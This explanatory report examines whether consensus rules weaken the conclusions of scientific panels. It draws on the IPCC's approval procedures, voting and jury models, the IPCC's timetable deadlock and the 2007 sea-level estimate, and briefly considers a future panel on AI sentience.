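# Lowest-Common-Denominator Bias in Consensus-Seeking Scientific Panels

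## What is a consensus panel, and what does "lowest common denominator" mean here?

A consensus panel is a group of experts or official delegates who must agree before the group issues its conclusions. Governments set up such panels when research offers many answers to a question and they need a single answer to make a policy decision. A panel shows a lowest-common-denominator effect if the need to agree weakens that answer to whatever the most doubtful member will accept. Critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, charge that it understates the danger of climate change because it publishes only what its most reluctant participants will accept. The same effect could in principle occur in any consensus panel.

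Most of the evidence on this effect comes from the IPCC, which has sought consensus since its founding in 1988 and now publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. The question also matters for panels that governments convene in the future. Such a panel might have to judge whether some artificial intelligence (AI) systems could suffer, and experts disagree about that far more deeply than they do about global warming.

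### How the IPCC makes a report

The members of the IPCC are countries, whose delegates make the major decisions in plenary sessions, while scientists write the reports. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the elected officers of each Working Group choose the authors. The three Working Groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. Their authors assess the published literature rather than doing new research for the report. They revise each chapter twice, first after a review by outside experts and then after a review by experts and governments together.

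Governments have more control over some of the resulting texts than others. The chapters contain the full assessment, and their authors remain responsible for the content. Scientists also write the Technical Summary, which condenses the chapters. Governments "accept" both, which in IPCC vocabulary means that they find the material comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated it line by line. Most press coverage is based on the short Summary for Policymakers. Governments "approve" this text, which means that delegates discuss and agree on every line.

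An approval session usually takes about a week. The draft appears on a large screen, and delegates comment sentence by sentence while the report's authors explain the evidence and propose new wording. When delegates can't agree on a sentence, those who disagree move to a smaller meeting to look for a compromise. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024), which draws on observation of the sessions for the IPCC's sixth assessment, counts only about forty governments that took an active part. The report's authors have some protection because, as Kari De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval*, the IPCC would expose itself to severe criticism if delegates changed a statement without the authors' consent.

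Agreement therefore happens at two levels, among the scientists in a chapter team and among the governments in plenary. The "most reluctant participant" may be a scientist or a diplomat, and critics do not always say which they mean. The best-known complaint, about the sea-level estimate in the IPCC's 2007 report, concerned a chapter team.

Both levels have a formal way to record dissent. Lead Authors must include scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Principle 10 of the IPCC's (2013) principles for its work requires delegates to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail to agree on a report, they must explain their differing views and, on request, record them.

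Governments seldom use this option, as the geographer Mike Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*. Jim Skea listed some of the cases in *Aspiring to consensus*, a 2025 talk he gave as IPCC chair. In a 2007 footnote, Austria declined to agree that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030. In another footnote to the same summary, Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects. Saudi Arabia and the United States both attached reservations to the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. De Pryck finds that governments dislike seeing their names in a summary and prefer to put their reservations in the minutes. O'Reilly and colleagues write that participants regard such a footnote as a "dreadful threat", because readers would take it as a sign that the panel had not agreed.

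### Decision rules and the default outcome

People often confuse "consensus" with "unanimity." The table compares both with more familiar voting rules, using a panel of ten as an example.

| Rule | What it takes to adopt a statement | In a panel of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | More than half of the votes | Six votes in favour |
| Supermajority rule | A fixed share above one half, such as 80% | Eight votes in favour |
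| Unanimity rule | Every member votes for it | Ten votes in favour |
| Consensus rule | No member objects strongly enough to block it | No sustained objection, however many members stay silent |

Under a unanimity rule, a member with doubts must either vote for the statement or block it, but under a consensus rule the same member can keep quiet. The IPCC uses a consensus rule, and De Pryck describes closure there as the moment when silence fills the room because no delegate asks for the floor. That silence can come from conviction or from fatigue. "At 4 am you just say yes," one author told O'Reilly and colleagues. A consensus statement therefore gives outsiders less information about what each member believes than a vote would. A consensus rule also lets any determined member block a statement. A member who keeps refusing a statement that the others accept is called a holdout.

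Every decision rule needs a default outcome for when the panel fails to agree. The IPCC has more than one. If delegates cannot agree on a procedural matter, they must follow the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. If they cannot agree on the text of a report, the formal default is to record the differing views. In practice, governments can also agree to delete the sentence or figure. Deleting something from the Summary for Policymakers does not change the scientists' own text. For example, a figure on climate investment that was dropped from the 2022 summary still appears in the Technical Summary.

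Whole projects can stall in the same way. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a service that covers United Nations environmental talks, reported that delegates had again failed to agree on a timeline for the next set of IPCC reports. Some wanted the reports finished in time for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, and others wanted more time for governments to read the drafts. The delegates settled on a stopgap that let work continue in 2026. A member who is content with this sort of default has less reason to give way.

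### Two descriptions of the same panel

People usually use the phrase "lowest common denominator" as a complaint, but an early application of it to the IPCC was a defence. The IPCC's second assessment, which governments approved in 1995, stated that "the balance of evidence" suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". An energy-industry lobby group and the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the panel of claiming too much, saying its authors had removed expressions of doubt from the underlying chapter after governments had accepted it.

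Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, replied that the sentence was no longer radical and reflected "a lowest-common-denominator consensus view of the vast majority of scientists". Paul Edwards is a historian of climate science, and Stephen Schneider was a climatologist who had taken part in the assessment. They use the phrase to present the claim as safe, because it is so modest that nearly every specialist could sign it. Agreement by a "vast majority" is also a looser standard than unanimity.

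Their article hints at what the modesty may have left out. Schneider put the likelihood that natural variability had not caused the past century's half-degree of warming at about 80 to 90 percent, while the article described the panel's joint position as "more likely than not". The two claims differ slightly, because the sun or volcanoes could also have caused warming without any human help, and Schneider was only one scientist among hundreds. Still, later critics have this kind of gap in mind, where an individual expert has a high credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) and the panel's statement conveys a lower one.

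Thirteen years later, Edwards (2010) described the IPCC in almost the opposite terms. *A Vast Machine* argued that the panel's assessments do not suppress controversy and that it "brings controversy within consensus, capturing the full range of expert opinion". Hulme quotes both descriptions as a sign that participants and observers have never settled which kind of consensus the IPCC produces. He adds that guidance for the sixth assessment asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" but did not explain what this meant or how to do it.

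The two descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because they suit different kinds of statement. Scientists who disagree about a claim can jointly assert only the part they share, while those who disagree about a number can agree on a range that includes all their estimates. For example, the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 2 to 4.5°C when Edwards wrote. An expert who favoured 2.5°C could endorse that range as comfortably as one who favoured 4°C.

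Discussion can also change members' minds, so a panel's consensus need not be limited to what they agreed on at the start. Schneider recalled that at the 1995 plenary in Madrid, a delegate from Kenya moved to drop the disputed chapter from the report. After meeting for several hours with about half a dozen of the chapter's authors, the delegate told the plenary that he had no remaining objections. Schneider was a partisan witness and was paraphrasing from memory. The drafting group had also revised the text in the meantime, so it is unclear how much the delegate changed his mind and how much the new wording satisfied him.

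### Four ways for a statement to be weak

"Weak" covers several different things, and the evidence on the IPCC is hard to read without separating them. Suppose that the research on climate sensitivity supported a central estimate of 3°C and a range of 2 to 4°C. A panel could weaken that finding by:

- publishing a lower central value, such as 2.5°C;
- keeping 3°C but widening the range to 1 to 5°C;
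- using vaguer wording, for instance that warming "could be considerable";
- leaving the subject out.

Only the lower central value is by itself a directional bias, meaning a systematic error towards one side, and even then a single low figure is just an error unless it is part of a pattern. A wider range tells policymakers less but does not move the middle. It may even make the risk look larger, because it includes more of the unlikely but extreme outcomes. Vague wording leaves readers to supply their own number, and if the panel says nothing, they keep whatever they believed before.

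Wider ranges, vague wording and omissions can still bias a report in one direction if a panel applies them unevenly. A panel that trims only the top of its ranges, or omits only its most alarming findings, will understate the risk even if every sentence it publishes is accurate. But showing this bias requires separate evidence. According to De Pryck, researchers have suggested that governments weaken summaries by inserting vague terms, caveats and qualifications. A critic who documents such insertions has shown that the text became vaguer, but must still show that readers come away with an estimate that is too low.

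### Sentience and sentience candidates

The concept that would matter most to a panel on AI comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Birch holds that scientists have no secure consensus about which brain mechanisms produce sentience, and that further research is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Because policymakers cannot wait for an answer that may never arrive, he proposes a category that requires less evidence.

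A system is a sentience candidate, on Birch's definition, if there is an evidence base that meets two conditions:

- (a) it implies "a realistic possibility of sentience" in the system, one that "it would be irresponsible to ignore" in policy decisions affecting that system;
- (b) it is "rich enough to allow the identification of welfare risks" and to let people design and assess precautions.

Condition (a) doesn't require certainty or even a high probability. Condition (b) concerns whether anyone knows enough to act, so a system could meet (a) and still fail to qualify if nobody could work out what would harm it. Where the evidence falls short, Birch classes a system as an investigation priority if human activity affects it and more research could plausibly make it a candidate. He counts all adult vertebrates, octopuses and adult insects as sentience candidates, and spiders and nematode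 worms as investigation priorities.

Calling an insect a sentience candidate is thus a weaker claim than calling it sentient. It is a claim about the state of the evidence, so a scientist who personally doubts that insects feel anything can consistently accept it. Birch calls this kind of agreement a "meta-consensus", in which researchers who dispute which theory of sentience is true may still agree on which theories are realistic possibilities. His proposed list for animal brains runs from theories that require structures found only in primates to theories on which an insect's brain could be enough. This is close to what Edwards meant by controversy within consensus, since the members agree on the range of theories and leave open which one is true.

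A panel either applies the label "sentience candidate" or does not, so it cannot compromise by lowering a central value or widening a numerical range. If its members could not agree, the panel would have to use vague wording or say nothing, and the effect of saying nothing would depend on the default outcome.

This leaves two questions for the evidence. Does a consensus rule weaken a panel's statements, and if so, does it push them in one direction? Would it do the same to a panel deciding whether an AI system is a sentience candidate?

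## How can a consensus rule weaken what a panel says?

A consensus rule can weaken a panel's statements even if every member reads the evidence competently and reports it honestly, because the panel can publish only what its most reluctant member will accept. How much the rule weakens them depends on the question, the panel's size, and what happens if the panel fails to agree.

### Five experts and one probability

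Suppose five experts must advise a government on the probability of a harmful event. Their best estimates are 5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with an average of 22% and a median of 20%. They work under a unanimity rule, and each votes only for statements that fit their own best estimate.

If the government asks them to complete the sentence "the probability is at least x%", the expert who believes 5% will reject any higher number, and the panel can agree only on "at least 5%". If the government asks for "at most x%", the expert who believes 40% will reject any lower number, and the panel can agree only on "at most 40%". Looser rules give narrower answers from the same five opinions:

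| Votes needed | Highest "at least" the panel can adopt | Lowest "at most" the panel can adopt | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 5% | 40% | 5 to 40% |
| Four of five | 15% | 30% | 15 to 30% |
| Three of five | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The strict rule makes the combined answer vague without lowering it. The ranges of 5 to 40% and 15 to 30% have the same midpoint, 22.5%, which is close to the experts' average. The answer is biased up or down only if the panel publishes just one end of the range. If a government asks for the minimum risk that all the experts agree on, the panel will answer "at least 5%", which is less than a quarter of the average estimate. If an insurer asks for a maximum, the panel will answer 40%, nearly twice the average.

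Many scientific conclusions state a minimum without using the words "at least". The IPCC's 1995 sentence about a "discernible human influence", for example, claimed only that the influence was greater than zero. A yes-or-no question can even leave the panel with no answer. If the government asked the five experts whether the probability exceeds 10%, four would say yes and one would say no, so the panel could adopt neither answer.

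A consensus rule narrows the range a little, because doubtful members can keep quiet. If each of the five members tolerates a figure up to five percentage points from their own estimate, the panel can agree on "at least 10%" and "at most 35%". The lowest and highest estimates still determine these limits.

Larger panels tend to include more extreme members. If expert estimates in a field are spread evenly between 0 and 60% and a convenor picks panellists at random, the middle estimate will be around 30% whatever the panel's size. The lowest estimate will, on average, be 60% divided by one more than the number of members, or 10% for a panel of five, 5.5% for ten and 2.9% for twenty. A large panel that answers only the "at least" question will therefore tend to report less risk than a small one drawn from the same field.

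### How agreement shrinks as a panel grows

If each of a panel's n members independently accepts a given sentence with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them accept it is 0.9^n. The table compares this with an 80% supermajority rule.

| Members | All accept | At least 80% accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 93% |
| 15 | 21% | 94% |
| 20 | 12% | 96% |

As the panel grows, a supermajority becomes more likely because the share of members who accept settles close to 90%, safely above the threshold. Unanimity becomes less likely because each extra member might refuse. A panel of fifteen would have an even chance of unanimity only if each member were about 95% likely to accept.

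A panel that cannot agree on a sentence usually redrafts it. Suppose that a panel of fifteen has three versions of the same finding: a strong one that each member independently accepts with probability 0.9, a milder one at 0.95 and a weak one at 0.99. The chances of unanimity are 21%, 46% and 86%. A panel that starts with the strong version and works downwards will often end with the weak one, even though at least twelve of the fifteen would accept the strong version in 94% of cases. This is the simplest form of the lowest-common-denominator effect, and a few ordinary doubts spread across many people are enough to produce it.

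These figures depend heavily on the assumption that members' answers are independent. Real panellists read the same papers, and some sentences are easier for everybody to accept than others. Suppose half of all draft sentences are clear-cut, and each member accepts them with probability 0.99, while the other half are contentious, and each member accepts them with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but all fifteen members accept 45% of sentences instead of 21%, and at least twelve accept 84% instead of 94%. If the members' views matched perfectly, the size of the panel would not affect the chance of agreement.

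Discussion makes members' judgments even less independent. A member with a good argument can win over several others, and a member with a mistaken objection can drop it after hearing an answer. Members also give way because they are tired or don't want to be the only one objecting. All of these raise the chance of agreement above 0.9^n, so the formula is best used as an estimate of how often fifteen people would agree if nobody talked. Agreement can also become less likely, because one member's doubt may spread or a convenor may recruit known opponents for balance.

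### Why disagreement favours the default outcome

Members of a panel weigh a draft against what will happen if they reject it. Suppose the five experts must agree on a single figure, and officials will treat the risk as zero if they fail. Each expert will accept a proposed figure if it is closer to their own estimate than zero is. The expert who believes 5% will refuse 12%, because 12 is seven points from 5 and zero is only five points away, and will accept nothing above 10%. The others would accept much higher figures (up to 30% for the expert who believes 15%), but the panel cannot publish more than 10% because all five must agree.

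A different default reverses the result. Suppose the law requires officials to assume a probability of 50% whenever the experts fail to agree. The expert who believes the probability is 40% will now refuse anything below 30%, and the rest prefer a figure in the thirties to 50%, so the same five people, under the same consensus rule, will publish a number between 30% and 50%.

If the default lies between the members' estimates, the panel can't change it. With a default of 20%, experts who estimate 5% and 15% accept only lower figures, and experts who estimate 30% and 40% accept only higher ones, so the official figure stays at 20%. A consensus rule thus protects the default, whatever it is, and produces a directional bias if the default is above or below what the evidence supports.

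### The dispute over the IPCC's timetable

The clearest current example involves a schedule rather than a scientific finding, which makes the role of the default easier to see. The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024, governments failed to agree on dates for its three Working Group reports, and they failed again at each of the next five sessions, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

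Governments disagree about whether all three reports must be ready for the second global stocktake, a review of the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief, a climate science and policy news service, reported in its October 2026 *Q&A* on the Addis Ababa session that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake.

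The case for a slower schedule has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, notes that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Meeting that date would leave less than three years for the work. Bomzan also lists the four options that delegates had identified by the end of the session. Two would finish all three reports by September or October 2028, and the other two in February or July 2029. Even the fastest would deliver the second and third reports after the technical phase had ended.

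Delay favors the governments that want later reports. Skea had warned that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. In early December 2026, governments met online again and postponed the decision until their next session, which will be in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief. They will therefore miss Skea's deadline, and the governments that wanted later reports have very likely got them without winning an argument or a vote.

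Those governments may not have planned this. They say that developing countries need more time to review drafts, and a government could sincerely hold that view and block a faster schedule for that reason alone. But the default gave them no reason to compromise, because drafting continued under stopgap decisions and each failed meeting mainly disadvantaged the governments that wanted speed. After the March 2026 session, Skea told Carbon Brief that the formal decisions reached by consensus "were more to postpone the decision making than they were to take decisions".

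The same governments negotiated the 2027 budget under the same rule, and the two subjects became linked when some delegations objected to budget proposals that seemed to assume a particular timetable. But the default was very different. The IPCC would have had to shut down some of its activities if governments had not agreed by the end of the year, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* of December 2026. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, wrote that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. No government had publicly asked for that outcome, and on 4 December they agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise". An IPCC co-chair said that work would go on "under very difficult conditions". So the deadlocked governments could reach a consensus when failure threatened both camps, though only a narrow and temporary one.

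Fewer than ten African countries managed to take part in that online meeting, according to a negotiator from Chad. More than thirty had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes if no delegation objects, and delegations that cannot connect have no chance to object.

An objection has less effect on a text when the panel can adopt it without consensus, as an episode at the IPCC's October 2025 session in Lima shows. Saudi Arabia asked the panel to delete two paragraphs that took note of the projected budgets for 2027 and 2028, on the ground that they would prejudge the timetable. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the IPCC's legal officer then advised that the financial procedures already required the panel to note these budgets, so it did not need consensus to do so. Saudi Arabia accepted the explanation and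 asked for a clarification instead, and the panel added a footnote.

Delegates at the same session could not approve the minutes of earlier meetings. Saudi Arabia rejected one set because it contained "quantifiers", phrases indicating how much support a proposal had received. France also rejected it, partly because readers could not tell which country had put forward which opinion. The panel postponed the decision. Under a consensus rule, even the record of a meeting can leave out how many members agreed.

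A consensus rule does little harm where members mostly agree, so the rule alone does not explain the deadlock. The IPCC also worked by consensus during its fifth and sixth assessments, and governments settled those timetables with little difficulty, according to IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*. Governments now disagree strongly about the dates, and failing to decide suits some of them better than others.

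### Voting against one's own evidence

So far we have assumed that each member accepts or refuses a statement according to their own opinion. Game theorists have questioned whether a rational member would do so. Their standard model comes from criminal juries, where a unanimity rule is meant to protect the innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that the rule can instead make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted.

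In their model every juror wants the correct verdict, and each has a private piece of evidence that is probably but not certainly right. The jury convicts only if all members vote guilty and otherwise acquits. The vote of a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence therefore changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, so she should ask what she would believe if they did. If each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time and the other eleven have voted according to theirs, there are eleven pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence. The odds that the defendant is guilty are then nearly 5,000 to 1, so she should vote guilty despite her own evidence.

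Every juror can reason in this way, but if they all ignored their evidence the other votes would tell her nothing. The model settles at a point in between, where a juror with evidence of innocence votes guilty with some probability s. If p is the chance that a piece of evidence is right, n is the number of jurors, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, s solves this equation:

[(p + (1 − p)s) / ((1 − p) + ps)]^(n − 1) = p / (1 − p)

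The fraction on the left compares how often a juror votes guilty when the defendant is guilty with how often a juror does so when the defendant is innocent. Raised to the power n − 1, it measures how strongly all the other guilty votes together point to guilt. The right-hand side measures how strongly the juror's own evidence points to innocence. When the two balance, she has no reason to prefer either vote. With p at 0.7, the equation gives these results:

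| Jurors | Jurors with evidence of innocence who vote guilty anyway | Innocent defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted if everyone voted on their own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 0.07% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | under 0.0001% |

Wrongful convictions rise with the size of a unanimous jury, although people usually expect a larger one to be safer. If all twelve jurors voted on their own evidence, they would acquit about 99% of guilty defendants, because one juror with misleading evidence is enough to prevent a conviction. If they voted strategically, they would acquit 48%.

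For a scientific panel, adopting a statement corresponds to a jury convicting, and failing to agree corresponds to acquitting. If members vote on their own evidence, the panel almost never adopts a statement, which is an extreme lowest-common-denominator effect. Strategic reasoning has the opposite effect. A doubtful scientist may think that her objection matters only if all fourteen of her colleagues are already convinced, and that if so many capable people are convinced, she has probably missed something. She keeps quiet, and the panel may then claim more than its members' separate judgements would support.

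How far this applies depends on where members get their evidence. In the jury model, each juror has evidence the others can't see, while members of an IPCC chapter team mostly assess the same published papers. A colleague's agreement still carries some information, since she may understand an ice-sheet model better than the others do, but much less than an independent piece of evidence would.

The model also leaves out two ordinary features of trials, which Peter Coughlan added in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000). The first is that a split jury does not normally acquit; the judge declares a mistrial, and the prosecution can try again. With this default outcome, a juror's vote matters in two situations. If all the others vote guilty, her vote for innocence causes a mistrial, and if all the others vote innocent, her vote for guilt does the same. She can no longer infer from the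 fact that her vote matters that everyone else believes the defendant guilty, so she has less reason to set her own evidence aside, and voting honestly can be the rational choice. The second feature is that jurors talk before they vote, and experiments have tested this addition directly.

### What happened when groups could talk

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran a laboratory version of the jury model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). A computer randomly chose one of two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with seven blue and three red. Each participant privately saw the colour of one ball from the chosen jar, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Groups of three or six decided by majority or unanimity, with one colour as the default if a unanimous vote failed.

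Participants nearly always voted for the colour they had seen under majority rule, but many did not under unanimity. In groups of three, 36% of those whose ball pointed to the default voted against it, compared with the 31% the theory predicted. In groups of six, 48% did so, compared with a predicted 65%. People did vote strategically, but in larger groups they did so less than the theory predicted. If 48% of such jurors vote guilty in a group of six, the group convicts fewer than 7% of innocent defendants, compared with the predicted 19%. In the experiment, unanimous groups convicted the innocent less often than majority groups did.

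In some sessions, participants first took a non-binding straw poll and saw the result. Most reported their ball honestly and considered the count when they voted, which narrowed the difference between the two rules. However, a straw poll is a very limited form of discussion, because each person sends only one message and cannot reply.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) allowed much fuller communication. Groups of nine faced the same kind of jar problem, again with evidence that was right 70% of the time, and decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. In some sessions all members wanted the correct answer, and in others their interests conflicted. Some groups voted without contact, and others could first exchange typed messages. Without messages, the rules produced clearly different results, in the directions theory predicts. When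 groups could exchange messages, these differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. Participants mostly wrote to the whole group and told the truth about what they had seen.

The formula above shows how much a panel can gain by sharing evidence. Nine members who vote strategically under a unanimity rule, without talking, would wrongly reject the default in 20% of cases and wrongly keep it in 48%. Nine members who share all their evidence and follow the majority of it would be wrong about 10% of the time in either direction. Once they all know the same facts, even a unanimity rule need not stop them from acting on those facts.

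An IPCC chapter team meets repeatedly over several years and answers thousands of written comments, so its members have plenty of chances to learn what the others know. If they disagree because each knows something the others don't, the experiments suggest that a consensus rule should do little harm. It may even help, because a member whom the others can outvote gets less of a hearing. When experimenters charge participants for each message, groups that need only a majority talk less and the rules again produce different results, while groups that need everyone's agreement keep talking.

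But the experiments do not cover the disagreements that trouble scientific panels most. A participant who learns that seven of nine balls were red has no reason to keep believing in the blue jar. Two glaciologists can read the same twenty papers and still disagree about whether to trust a model of ice flow, even though neither has any evidence the other lacks. The laboratory groups also had no published positions to defend or employers to satisfy, and they settled each question within minutes. Scientists bring their own habits, including a reluctance to sound alarmist that they might show under any rule.

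The conflicting interests in Goeree and Yariv's sessions were mild compared with those of governments. The delegates arguing over the IPCC's timetable have met six times in person and once online since January 2024, and they already know each other's views.

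## What happened to the ice-sheet estimate in the IPCC's 2007 report?

The scientists who wrote the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007) had read the same papers on Antarctica but disagreed about what its ice would do next. They projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, a range that left out any future acceleration in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Critics blame this omission on the need for consensus, while several of the authors reply that they had no sound basis for a larger number.

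### Why the ice sheet had seemed stable

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, and much of it rests on rock below sea level. Snow adds ice to the interior. The ice then moves towards the coast, fastest in channels called ice streams, and ends in floating shelves that hold back the ice behind them. If warmer water thins the shelves, the ice streams can speed up and carry more ice into the ocean. In the early 2000s, scientists could estimate snowfall and surface melting reasonably well, but they had much more trouble predicting how the ice would flow.

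The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, but most specialists thought this would take several centuries. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019), a history of environmental assessments, traces that view through the IPCC's first three reports. The 1990 report called rapid disintegration within a century "unlikely". The 2001 report called a large loss of ice "very unlikely during the 21st century" and projected that Antarctica would gain mass from heavier snowfall. It allowed for up to three metres of sea-level rise from West Antarctica over the next thousand years.

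The IPCC's 2001 report had also left changes in West Antarctic ice flow out of its numerical range for 2100. The omission seemed fairly harmless while most experts expected no such changes before then. But in 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Satellite measurements then indicated that Antarctica as a whole was losing ice. According to *Antarctica and the IPCC*, no existing model could simulate the break-up of the shelves or the acceleration that followed.

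### Four options and the one the authors took

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reconstructed the choice from interviews and published documents. The authors of the 2007 report could have:

- used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their faults;
- made several rough estimates by simpler methods, published them all and discussed how far to trust each one;
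- published only what they could calculate well and labelled it a probable minimum;
- published what they could calculate well and assumed that ice flow would stay roughly constant.

They chose to hold the flow constant. They calculated how much the sea would rise as its water warmed and expanded, mountain glaciers melted, and the surfaces of the ice sheets gained snow or melted. They then added a small amount for ice flow, at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003. They had rejected the rough estimates partly because that research was new and had not yet passed peer review. They had also considered the "minimum" label, but one difficulty was that, as they wrote in the Summary for Policymakers, the flow could decrease as well as increase.

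The summary's table gave the range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres under a heading that excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". According to a nearby paragraph, if the contribution from ice flow grew in proportion to the rise in global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would increase by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, which would put the highest figure at up to 0.79 metres. The summary added that larger values could not be excluded and that too little was known to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

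They wrote that there was "no consensus" about how the flow of Antarctic ice might change in the longer term. The projections chapter of the full report, IPCC (2007), contains both sides of the argument. Some researchers argued that Antarctica had probably lost ice during the last warm period between ice ages, because the sea then stood four to six metres higher than today and melting in Greenland might not account for all of that. Other researchers saw too little evidence that fast flow could last. They calculated that the existing ice streams could release only enough ice to raise the sea by about 0.6 metres, and that a larger loss would require new streams to form.

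The same chapter expressed confidence that faster flow from West Antarctica would not raise sea level by more than about 10 millimetres a year, or a metre in a century. This upper limit did not appear in the table, though it shows that scientists on the panel could agree on a number for the extreme case.

The panel weakened its estimate mainly by omission, one of the four ways a panel can weaken a statement. New observations showed ice speeding up, so most of the omitted possibilities were at the high end, and the published range was too low to reflect what the authors thought possible. The default also mattered, because when the authors could not settle how the flow would change, the calculation went ahead as if it would not change.

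### How the writing groups worked

For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed scientists involved in the assessments and compared the 2001 and 2007 reports. The IPCC authors agreed that new data were the main reason the earlier consensus broke down, but the three researchers concluded that the way the IPCC organised the work increased the uncertainty.

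Earlier reports had a chapter on sea level, but for 2007 the leaders of the physical science group divided the subject among four chapters, on observed snow and ice, observed changes in the ocean, past climates, and projections. The teams were also new. According to the IPCC's author list, several people who wrote the snow and ice chapter specialized in ice sheets or ice shelves, while several who wrote about observed sea level specialized in ocean physics. No single team had to give one account of the ice sheet's past, present and future.

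*Discerning Experts*, by Oppenheimer and colleagues, shows that the report ended up with more than one message about the ice sheets. The snow and ice chapter concluded that the two ice sheets had "very likely" been adding to sea-level rise since 1993. The report's projections, however, remained consistent with the older view of a stable Antarctica. Deadlines also mattered, because some of the higher estimates appeared in journals only after the report's cut-off date.

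The people O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed about the case described various ways of trying to reach agreement, but never mentioned pressure to agree. This counts against a simple explanation based on consensus. The researchers thought the IPCC authors were perhaps right not to force a consensus that did not exist. They also noted that the IPCC authors could have published the range of possible numbers and said openly that the experts disagreed, as had been done for climate sensitivity.

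O'Reilly (2009), in *Assessing Assessments*, an early summary of the project, reported that many people involved thought the authors brave for leaving the ice sheets out, while others thought it a serious error. The climatologist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, read the 2012 study and found no misconduct by the scientists. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, she put more blame on overconfidence in the 2001 report and on the 2007 authors' failure to explain why they had become less certain. She too would have published the full range of plausible outcomes.

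The interviews have limits as evidence. They took place between 2008 and 2011, when the decision was already controversial and participants had reasons to defend their part in it. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton University, co-authored the study and had been an IPCC author and a public critic of the decision. He also co-wrote the 2013 paper on the four options, the 2019 book and an expert survey that later produced higher figures. Much of the evidence for the critics' reading therefore comes from one overlapping group of researchers.

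### The dispute of 2007 and 2008

The first prominent attack came within weeks of the summary's release. James Hansen (2007), then a climate scientist at NASA, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that scientists were reluctant to tell the public how worried they were. He described a court case in which a lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He could not think of one, although private conversations and emails had convinced him that many were deeply concerned.

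Hansen thought scientists were cautious because those who played down the danger had more success winning research money. He recalled that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his work after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels. He admitted that he could not prove his explanation. He did not blame the IPCC's procedures, because he thought reticence was proper for a body that needed the agreement of most of the world's governments. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to write a separate, plainly worded report.

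Hansen also calculated that if the ice sheets added one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that amount doubled every decade, the total would reach about five metres by the 2090s. He said he could not prove that ten years was the right doubling time, and so far the loss has grown more slowly than that. Chris Stokes and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, put the recent loss at about 370 billion tonnes a year. That raises the sea by roughly one centimetre a decade, about half of what Hansen's example required by now.

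Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, gave the opposing view to a journalist whom Hansen quotes. Many people had urged the group to extrapolate from recent trends, Alley said, but "we dug our heels in" because "we don't know enough to give an answer". His side soon gained some support when a glacier in Greenland that had sped up slowed down again. Hansen replied that a single glacier's fluctuations were weak evidence about the whole ice sheet. Whoever was right, Alley described a group that refused to guess, and he did not mention a reluctant minority holding the others back.

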